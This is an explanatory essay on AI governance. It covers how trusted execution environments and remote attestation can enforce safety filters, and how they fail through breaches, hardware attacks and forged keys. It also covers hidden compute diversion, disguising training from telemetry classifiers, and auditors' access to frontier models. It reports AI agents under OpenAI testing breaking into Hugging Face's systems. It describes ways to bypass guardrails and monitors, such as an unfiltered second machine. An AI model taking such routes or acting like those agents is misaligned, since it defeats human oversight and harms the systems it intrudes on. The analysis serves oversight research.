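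Jin and colleagues would rather keep the filters open and improve them. They want researchers to establish which open guardrails are best practice through shared benchmarks and red-teaming, since few users will judge the code for themselves. Open filters suit a small developer whom nobody has reason to trust. A large developer that guards against skilled attackers has more to lose by publishing its filter, so a public program with secret filter weights and a tightly limited output seems a better compromise.

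### More monitoring means more code to trust

A monitor that runs inside the TEE joins the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must all work correctly. It is a sensitive addition because it reads every user's unencrypted text, including text from attackers, and is allowed to send data out of the TEE. A bug in it might expose every prompt, which can't happen with an outside monitor that sees only encrypted traffic.

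Jin and colleagues note, for example, that if the guardrail program in their own design had a flaw that let the developer's unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail and the attestation would still be valid. Their remedy is to let developers load only written instructions for the agent, never executable code.

CORDE's trusted parts include the hardware and its firmware, the system that identifies users, the vLLM serving software, the code that passes requests to the model, the ledger, and the software that connects to it. The automatic checker doesn't examine vLLM or the other parts that the team designated as trusted, so people have to review those. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) extends the list to the user's side, where the software that checks the attestation must also be correct.

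Much of this code would be there without a monitor, however, because any private service needs the hardware, an operating system and a serving program. In the code that CORDE's checker inspected, the team's own application and library made up 1,916 of the 41,622 statements (under 5 per cent), and most of the rest belonged to Rust's standard library. The ledger is the larger addition, but it runs in its own TEE and doesn't process conversations.

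Engineers can also offset the code a filter adds by removing code elsewhere. In October 2026 Tinfoil reported that it had replaced about a million lines of general-purpose firmware with 300 lines of assembly code written for its own machines. It moved much of the complexity into steps before launch that the measurement covers. Even with a filter of a few thousand lines, such a machine would have far less code to trust than it had before.

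Keeping the attested software small is easier than managing changes to it. Attackers adapt, so a provider has to revise its filters often, and Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems of private safeguards. Tinfoil builds each release from public code and records its measurement in a public transparency log. Its client software refuses to connect to a machine whose measurement doesn't match the published one, so customers don't have to approve each new version by hand. A malicious release would be visible in the log, but the client software would accept it until someone read the new code and reported the problem.

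## What remote attestation does not prove

An auditor who uses attestation to confirm that prompts are private, or that a model's safety filter is running, assumes that the measurement was complete, the software is sound, and the hardware and its signing keys are intact. An auditor checking a whole data centre must also assume that no unreported machine is running beside the attested one. Since 2025, researchers and attackers have broken most of these assumptions in working systems.

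### Settings outside the measurement

Meta hired two security companies to examine WhatsApp's Private Processing. According to heise's *Writing Help*, they listed 49 vulnerabilities, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 12 weeks of effort and rates eight of its 28 issues as high severity, four as medium, four as low and twelve as informational. The high-severity issues could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. The review took place before launch, so Meta could fix them before they put users' messages at risk.

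Four of the problems that Trail of Bits describes would have let an attacker compromise the system while users' phones still accepted the attestation.

| Gap | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after the measurement | Run unmeasured code inside the TEE | Strict checks on those settings |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware | Read messages or encryption keys | Tampering with the tables now changes the measurement |
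| The system believed the firmware's own account of its security patches | Pass off old, vulnerable firmware as up to date | The system now checks the patch level against a certificate signed by AMD |
| Nothing tied an attestation to one connection | Break into one TEE once, then impersonate it indefinitely | Each attestation is now valid for one connection only |

Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, for reasons given in the published audit.

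Gaps like these threaten oversight as much as secrecy. An insider who can add code that copies messages can probably also add code that switches off a safety filter, and an auditor's check would pass in both cases. Meta wanted to find the gaps because it was trying to convince users that their messages were private. A developer that resents a monitoring rule has less reason to look for them, so an auditor would have to search for unmeasured settings.

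Gloria Z thinks incomplete measurement may be the most likely way for attestation systems to fail, because many small things affect how a model runs and an adversary can exploit any of them without breaking the cryptography. Even a fingerprint of the model's weights can be incomplete. If the method doesn't fix the order of the weights, or checks them too early in the loading process, two models that behave very differently could share a fingerprint.

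Trail of Bits considers the problems it found to be implementation mistakes, not fundamental flaws in TEEs, but expects other teams to make the same mistakes.

### Approved software with a flaw in it

The measurement stays the same if an attacker takes over attested software after launch. This happened in November 2026 at NEAR AI, a company that runs open models in TEEs and sells access to them. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that served the models, and could then run code on one inference server. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode. From there the intruder reached other systems, downloaded account details for about 100 users, and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older service that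 didn't use TEEs. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had read stored conversations from its discontinued Private Chat product.

The company revoked administrators' credentials, fixed SGLang on all its servers, reported the flaw to the SGLang project and notified the affected users. It acknowledged that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment. The server's attestation was presumably valid throughout, because the server was running exactly the software NEAR AI had published, which contained the flaw.

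Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, also reports two mistakes by NEAR AI itself. It had not set a password on SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug in its own proxy let an outside request reach them. Miller dates the intrusion to between 6 and 8 November.

An ordinary server with the same flaws would have exposed the same requests, but customers had paid for protection that the TEE couldn't give. The intruder might also have been able to bypass a monitor inside the machine.

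Insecure code is common in software written for TEEs. *What You Trust Is Insecure* (Niu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 241 open-source projects and found insecure practices in 61 of them, such as secrets written directly into the code or missing checks on incoming data. Only 28 of the projects protected AI models, and all of them used older kinds of TEE that seal a small program instead of a whole virtual machine, so the rate of insecure practices is at best a rough guide to today's AI services.

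An intruder who takes over the operating system's kernel after startup could also replace programs or change settings without altering the launch measurement. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil narrows this gap with a small program that runs first, enforces a configuration file covered by the measurement, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. The measurement then covers much more of the startup process, but it still can't reveal a later break-in.

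### A private server in developer mode

Phala also sells private inference in TEEs, but intruders stole customers' prompts because one of its servers was not using the protection properly. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, uncovered the theft. Between July and November 2026, it sent AI providers about two million prompts containing unique web links and passwords, then watched for anyone who used them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that intruders had been stealing data from three providers for months without their knowledge. Some of the stolen prompts carried a zero-data-retention flag.

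OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped the three, which Miller says appear to be AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. OpenRouter also stopped offering 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, to customers who ask for zero retention.

Miller says the breached Phala server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The intruder also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that some of Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a development mode. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's business, but sent none after 11 November.

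Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier, separate attack in June, in which someone used a bug in the company's cloud management interface to change other customers' confidential virtual machines. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and emailed the customers affected.

Attestation could have helped Phala's customers only if their software had required a valid attestation before sending each prompt. A customer who uses a gateway without checking attestation is relying on a promise, just as with an ordinary provider. Such promises are weak. Dragos found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened the secret links in about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero retention or no data collection. So the Phala case is a poor argument for giving up on TEEs. The sample is also too small to show that TEE providers are less secure than others, since the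 three dropped providers carry at most 0.5 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic.

### What volunteer reviewers caught

NEAR AI and Phala build on public code, which should let outsiders find such problems before attackers do. teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had voluntarily reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions required no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy shielded them from outside requests. It missed the bug in the proxy and the function that could run an attacker's code. NEAR AI had still not set a password when the intruder arrived in November.

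Reviewers did worse with Venice, a company that resells private inference from other providers. In November a researcher known as KTibow reported a weakness in Venice's end-to-end encryption that would let an insider, or anyone who breached Venice's servers, read the model's answers. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing the weakness, and Miller had done one of those reviews.

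Miller knows of only one professional audit in this area, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack, software that NEAR AI, Phala and Venice's encryption all depend on. None of the private inference providers Miller knows of pays outsiders a bounty for finding flaws in this software. WhatsApp's system, by comparison, had two paid audits before launch. Publishing code makes a review possible, but it doesn't ensure that a skilled person will spend weeks on one or that the company will act on the result. Regulators should therefore ask who has inspected the code before they accept its publication as a safeguard.

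### Attacks on the hardware

A confidential virtual machine is supposed to detect attempts to alter its memory or replay old contents, but current Intel and AMD processors do not always do so. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google demonstrated this in September 2026 with a device that costs less than $200 to build. An attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to the machine.

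On an up-to-date Intel TDX system, the team read the private memory of a protected virtual machine. They also switched one into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the machine so that it showed no sign of tampering. They demonstrated both attacks only in TDX's default mode. Most seriously for attestation, they overwrote the launch measurement, so an attacker-controlled virtual machine could pass as a trusted one.

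An attack called TEE.fail had already worked against the same processors in October 2025. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs. Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on servers with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. TEE.fail also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because their protection depends on trusting a confidential virtual machine.

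The manufacturers don't regard such attacks as theirs to fix. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD accepts that TEE.fail works but plans no remedy, because physical attacks are outside the threat model for SEV-SNP. Reporting on Battering RAM, Kovacs wrote that Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically and pointed to an additional memory encryption feature in some of its processors. The researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could fix the vulnerability.

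That position is defensible for a large cloud company, whose guards, cameras and locked cages make it hard for a lone employee to tamper with a server. It is much weaker when the operator is the adversary, even though cloud companies advertise TEEs as protection against that threat. When a developer seals its weights on a customer's machines, the customer controls the building, and a $200 device costs very little compared with a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train. DDRop makes it hard to argue that Intel's or AMD's current processors meet RAND's level 4 on their own.

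GPUs have also had security gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its own memory, though the next generation does. No cloud company offered the newer chips in confidential mode at the time, so nobody could evaluate the overhead of that encryption. Research designs often assume the hardware is free of such problems. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to the properties of AI models, treats the H100 as trusted and leaves side channels to other researchers.

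Side channels need no physical access. For example, a research tool called TDXRay runs on the host and traces which parts of memory an Intel TDX virtual machine is using. It doesn't read the contents, but the pattern of use can reveal something about the work being done. AMD considered whether the techniques affected its own products and said, in a response also titled *TDXRay*, that all of them were already known, documented and out of scope. AMD advises developers to write software whose timing doesn't depend on secret data.

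Gloria Z points out that manufacturers can patch many side channels, and that a long list of vulnerabilities doesn't prove that an approach is hopeless. But some leaks come from features that make processors fast, and removing those features would make processors much slower. Timing and traffic volume can also help identify users even when the chip has no flaw. Most side channels threaten only secrecy, because observing a safety filter doesn't stop it from working. The exception is a leak that reveals a key, because an attacker could use the key to impersonate the machine.

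### Who holds the signing keys

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that a verifier checks an NVIDIA GPU's identity by following a chain of five certificates that ends with a root certificate. The check shows that NVIDIA recognises the chip, but it can't show that NVIDIA kept its keys safe or built the chip as it said it did.

Gloria Z warns that whoever has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can in principle sign a valid attestation report for any software without owning the chip. A hospital buying a private AI service can reasonably ignore the possibility that NVIDIA will forge a report to steal its records, but rival governments can't ignore the risk of forgery, especially if all the manufacturers are headquartered in the same country.

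A forged attestation defeats both weight confidentiality and runtime oversight. The model owner's key service would release the weights to a machine with no seal, and an auditor would approve a machine with no monitor.

Some defences reduce the danger of forged attestations. Meta added controls over which processors WhatsApp's system trusts and published the identities of its authorised machines in outside logs. An attestation signed with a key extracted from any other processor should then fail the check, but this doesn't help against an operator who attacks one of the listed machines. Designers could also require signatures from several independent parties, so that no single company could forge a report. Another approach derives a chip's identity from tiny random manufacturing differences, so the vendor doesn't have to install a secret.

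Attestation also relies on the cryptography behind digital signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026 but did not name any algorithms, so what they announced does not show that attestation is affected.

### A second machine beside the attested one

Suppose a developer proves to a regulator that every request to its attested machine passes through a safety filter, which would catch an employee's request for help attacking a water company. The developer's hypervisor can start another virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model or no filter. The employee's request could go there, and the attestation of the first machine would still be accurate. Isolation makes this harder to notice because neither machine can inspect the other. Gloria Z describes "the gaping hole in this plan" as the difference between attesting one deployment and monitoring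 a whole chip.

A second machine doesn't weaken the first machine's protection of its prompts and weights. If the weights belong to someone else, the second machine can't easily obtain them, because the owner's key service releases the key only to approved software. But a developer under inspection normally holds its own weights and can load them on any machine.

In an example from Gloria Z, a company declares that its 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, only run inference for certain models, but it secretly diverts 1 per cent of their capacity to training.

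hidden operations per second = 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷

time to reach 10²⁴ operations = 10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

MIRI has proposed a treaty that sets 10²⁴ operations as the "strict threshold" for training. The essay estimates, very roughly, that a training run of that size on hidden computing power would take about 100 days. If inspectors could limit the hidden share to 0.1 per cent, the same run would take more than three years, which shows how exact an inspection would have to be.

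Inspectors therefore need to account for all the computing in the building. They could compare the declared work with the data centre's electricity use and network traffic. They could also rerun a random sample of declared jobs on a separate protected machine, to catch a company that exaggerates the size of its legitimate work to hide other computing. Another check is to have a GPU do a quick calculation with data that should be in its memory. If the memory holds something else, the GPU can't return the result in time. An operator's false declarations would have to be consistent with all of these checks. However, researchers have tested such methods mostly on small models and not in working data centres.

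### Telling training from inference

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether readings from a GPU reveal what kind of work it is doing. They read nine counters that NVIDIA's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic, once a second. This doesn't measurably slow the GPU, whereas an earlier proposal based on detailed profiling made the work at least 13 times slower.

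A classifier trained on readings from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models could tell training from other work, such as inference, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, 98.2 per cent of the time. The method works because training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on that token, and therefore about three times as much energy. A developer can spread the extra energy use over time or mix it with other work, but can't avoid it.

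Rahman and Tajdari also tested deliberate deception over five rounds, inventing ways to disguise training and then retraining the classifier to catch them. When they assumed that the cheater had a full copy of the classifier, the best disguises evaded the classifier up to 94 per cent of the time. After they retrained it on some of these disguises, it caught 43 to 87 per cent of similar ones it hadn't seen.

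Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were much easier to detect, with at least 99.6 per cent caught. This is encouraging because nobody trains a very large model on one GPU. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs at a time, far fewer than the hundred or so that the company in Gloria Z's example would divert.

Small error rates also matter at the scale of a data centre. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. If that rate held across the 10,000 GPUs, and 100 of them were secretly being used for training, a single check would flag about 99 of those 100 and 303 of the others. Repeated checks would clear some of the 303, but inspectors would still need a way to investigate the rest.

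A classifier like this can't identify the unfiltered copy of the model in the earlier example, because a model uses the same kind of computation to help attack a water company as it does to help write a shopping list. Counters might show that the building is doing more inference than its owner declared, but not that a filter is missing.

The results also assume that nobody has falsified the readings. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the machine. But a data centre owner could falsify them to deceive a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari say that the regulator would then need tamper-proof counters, a signed channel for the readings, and proof that the genuine monitoring program is running. That proof is a form of attestation, so the method has the same problems with broken hardware and vendors' keys. An electricity meter outside the server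 relies less on attestation but gives much less detail.

Counters can also leak secrets. Rahman and Tajdari describe theirs as preserving privacy because they contain no weights, prompts or training data, but also cite researchers who worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Gloria Z mentions the CounterSEVeillance attack, which recovered secrets from a TEE through a processor's performance counters. One reading a second reveals much less than those detailed counters do. But the more precisely inspectors account for a GPU's work, the more they are likely to learn about the model and its users.

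### What engineers can fix

The table separates problems that known methods can largely solve from what would remain afterwards.

| Limit | What it threatens | What helps | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings outside the measurement | Secrecy and oversight | Audits and fuller measurement | Little in principle, but each release can add new gaps |
| Flaws in attested software | Secrecy and oversight | Patches, audits and less code | Break-ins through flaws nobody has found |
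| Servers that bypass the TEE | Secrecy and oversight | User software that insists on valid attestation | Little in principle |
| Side channels | Mostly secrecy | Patches and careful programming | Leaks from features that make chips fast |
| Physical attacks | Secrecy and oversight | Guards, locked cages and redesigned chips | An adversary who owns the building |
| Vendors' signing keys | Secrecy and oversight | Several independent signers, open designs | Trust in whoever makes the chips |
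| Unreported machines | Oversight | Compute accounting | Honest counters that don't leak secrets |

AI may make audits cheaper. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how reviewers built tools to probe a production version of Intel's TDX firmware, found bugs in it, and tried using Google's Gemini to search the code for more. The firmware suited the Gemini experiment because it depends on almost no outside software, so the model had access to nearly everything relevant. Attackers can use AI too, and Miller places the November incidents in a wave of AI-assisted break-ins and research. A provider that audits its software once and never revisits it will probably fall behind attackers.

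Software updates can't fix a processor that accepts stale memory as current. According to The Hacker News, Intel and AMD left out a guarantee against this so that their TEEs could cover the large memories of cloud servers. A future chip could restore the guarantee, but cloud companies would have to replace their machines, and the new design might be slower.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance is that hardware is difficult to audit. Several projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish designs for security chips or parts of them, and some of this work is used in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Anyone can examine these designs for errors or hidden weaknesses, but confirming that a factory followed them is much harder because outsiders have little access to fabrication and supply chains. Letting an inspector into the factory would help, but everyone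 else would then have to trust the inspector.

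## How much access outside auditors need

Even an inspector who trusted every chip and signing key would learn only which software a data centre runs. To judge whether the model is dangerous, an auditor has to test it and perhaps examine its internals. Developers resist giving that access for many of the same reasons they encrypt their weights.

### What each kind of access can settle

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box.

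Black-box access means sending the model prompts and reading its answers. A developer can extend this access by showing the model's written reasoning, switching off the filters around the model, or supplying a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. An auditor who gets all this before release can find out how much the model would help someone who got past its safeguards. Tests of the public product can't determine this, because the safeguards hide what the model can do.

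Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as some of its activations or the probability it assigned to each token. It also lets auditors fine-tune the model on their own data, which shows how easily somebody could train it to stop refusing. Suppose a model always refuses to help the employee who wants to attack the water company. An auditor who can only send prompts will see those refusals but won't learn how the model would behave after a thief retrained a stolen copy.

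White-box access lets an auditor read and change any internal state, fine-tune the model towards any goal, and compute gradients, which show how a small change to any number inside the model would alter its output. If the model did help the employee, a white-box auditor could test whether it had recognised the request as harmful by altering its activations, which a grey-box auditor can only read. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can do all of this, but an auditor doesn't need a copy because the developer can carry out the same operations on its own servers at the auditor's request.

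### The 2024 argument and later tests

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Charnock's team, which includes Casper, repeats the main reasons. Auditors can try only a small fraction of possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on their skill at drawing out a model's abilities. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger).

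Later experiments support this argument only in part. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite two with contrasting results. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a game in which auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but a team with ordinary API access did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2026) found that deception detectors that use a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that use its text.

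Goyal and colleagues then measured what an auditor could use in place of deeper access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the depth of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network, a stand-in for computing power. They scored every combination and drew lines through those that worked equally well. These lines show where an auditor can trade one resource for another.

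In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Across 1,650 small classifiers, access to the internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting more outputs.

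In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different, carefully chosen input. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. An auditor that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries it made. Access to the numerical score behind each prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layers together added about 0.11 more. The layer nearest the input was particularly useful, plausibly because it still carried traces of the input the developer had used.

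The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The table gives the average AUROC.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Using a detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access also varied between models. From the text alone, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral, so a rule calibrated on Gemma could give auditors of the Mistral model too little access.

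These detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind of lie the detectors for two of the models scored close to chance. More training data generally made this worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the lies in that data. An auditor with full access could therefore still declare an unsafe model honest.

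According to Charnock's paper, different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable, which seems to contradict Goyal's results. The disagreement arises mostly because the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is checking. With predictions alone, no amount of data exposed the cheating developer, but for fairness, more queries helped more than access to the internals. Both positions need testing on harder cases. Two of Goyal's three tasks used toy classifiers with five inputs, and the third used benchmark transcripts. A better auditing method might also do more with the same resources.

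### Ranking access and ranking assurance

Charnock and colleagues also wanted a shared vocabulary for describing access in contracts and regulation, since a company can truthfully say that outsiders tested its model even if they had only a few days and a chat interface. Each of their three access levels covers the depth of model access and the information and time that evaluators receive.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
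|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, written reasoning, helpful-only and earlier versions, filters off | System prompt, topics in and out of the training data, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds the developer's test methods and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
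| AL3 | Adds full activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds a detailed account of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Releases that depend on the result |

The team thinks leading companies could provide AL2 now without significant security risk. It describes AL3 as experimental, and in January 2026 it found no case of an outside evaluator testing white-box access on a closed model.

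*Frontier AI Auditing*, published the same month with some of the same authors, ranks audits by how much the auditor must trust the company's word. At AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

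An auditor with access to every gradient of a model might still have to rely on the developer's assurance that customers use that same model. Auditors also can't tell from the weights whether managers ignored a warning or whether staff are using a more dangerous model internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for access to governance records, information on how computing power is allocated, and staff interviews, as well as to models. It also recommends that findings lapse automatically when the facts behind them change, since a new version of the model can make a report out of date within days.

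### The security case against wider access

Developers' simplest objection is that every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Auditors are already targets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and later systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, RAND doubted in 2024 that even developers could stop the most capable states from stealing weights, and a non-profit holding a copy would probably be easier to steal from.

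Although this is a good reason not to send the weights to an auditor, it's a poor reason to refuse white-box tests, because auditors can work at the developer's offices or through a restricted interface while the weights stay in place.

However, interfaces can also leak information about a model. Token probabilities can reveal its size and architecture, and Charnock's paper cites research in which activations and gradients helped recover parts of a model, including its weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model or tests its filters also learns how to defeat its safeguards, and the evaluator's notes would help an attacker.

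But ordinary customers already pose some of these risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used plain API access to infer a model's characteristics, extract training data and train imitations. An audit interface gives more access, but to far fewer people, and the developer can identify them all and log what they do. The lie-detection results suggest that this access could still be fairly limited, since one layer and a few thousand transcripts gave most of the benefit in that task. Detecting a dishonest developer requires more access, including to the layer nearest the input. Running that test inside a secure enclave whose software both sides can check would help.

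Evaluators who review several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. This is the hardest objection to outside access, because nobody can delete what an evaluator remembers. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. Proposed remedies include having the company's employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone from working inside two labs at once.

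Both remedies have drawbacks. Employees may speak less frankly to an evaluator when a colleague is in the room. A ban on working at two labs would leave each lab with fewer experts to draw on, from an already small pool, and make it harder to notice when one company does something much worse than another. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction. This is meant to keep auditors independent, but it would also discourage rivals from hiring evaluators for the secrets they know. Charnock's paper suggests more routine measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts, screening, and access only to what each person's task requires. Banks and drug companies already admit inspectors on similar terms.

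The security case rules out handing over weights and justifies supervising the deepest tests, but it doesn't explain why evaluators often get so little time. Longer tests take up the developer's staff and may delay a release, but those are mainly questions of cost.

### What evaluators have been given

Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had about a week or less with the model in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. Government institutes have sometimes received more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart several versions of their safeguards, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they are known to be weak.

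Some reviews have relied on documents more than on testing. When METR reviewed an Anthropic pilot risk report in 2025, Anthropic shared internal materials, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of a February 2026 report, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. With this kind of access, reviewers can find gaps in a company's reasoning without access to the weights, but they depend on the company for most of the facts.

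The most revealing case followed an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

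- The investigation covered seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The company's safeguards, its own investigation and the way the behaviour arose in training were all out of scope.
- The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
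- They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set on the last visit. METR says it significantly revised its report after each return visit. If the investigation had ended on schedule, OpenAI's choice of transcripts would have shaped the published account, even if nobody had meant to mislead.

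The investigators then had more text than they could read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to analyse it. METR warns that the model made errors and that the investigators could not rule out deception. They used about $400,000 worth of free API credits in six days, which supports Goyal's point that access is of limited use without computing power.

Developers promised outside auditors much more access in September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that evaluators would work inside the company with "access comparable to an employee's". They would watch models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. Anthropic also says it is giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training.

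Employee-like access needn't include the weights, since a well-secured developer keeps them from most of its own staff. Evaluators inside a company may see far more than a government institute with a test account, but the company chooses which evaluators to let in. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. On the same day, the company promised "wide-ranging access" to the organisation that had investigated OpenAI.

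The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, answered these offers with conditions. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the forum asked in a letter for the same access to systems, data and tools that internal assessors have, direct access to the board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. It also asked each lab to admit evaluators with different specialities. The prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the signatories.

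### What the law requires

Europe has the most specific rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, it calls for access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning. The code doesn't define what depth of access is appropriate, except to say that it may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three standards to their own three levels, which would make AL1 the minimum, but they acknowledge that other readings are possible.

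Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement takes effect in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would set national audit requirements.

Laws that rely on companies to report incidents can miss serious ones. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. That law covers "critical safety incidents", defined narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk, and leaves out behaviour during an evaluation. The outside investigation took place because OpenAI agreed to it. An annual audit would at least give outsiders a regular reason to ask what had gone wrong, but if the law did not specify what access auditors get, a company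 could comply by letting them prompt the model for a week.

### Who decides what the public learns

An auditor's access does the public little good if the company can edit the results. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

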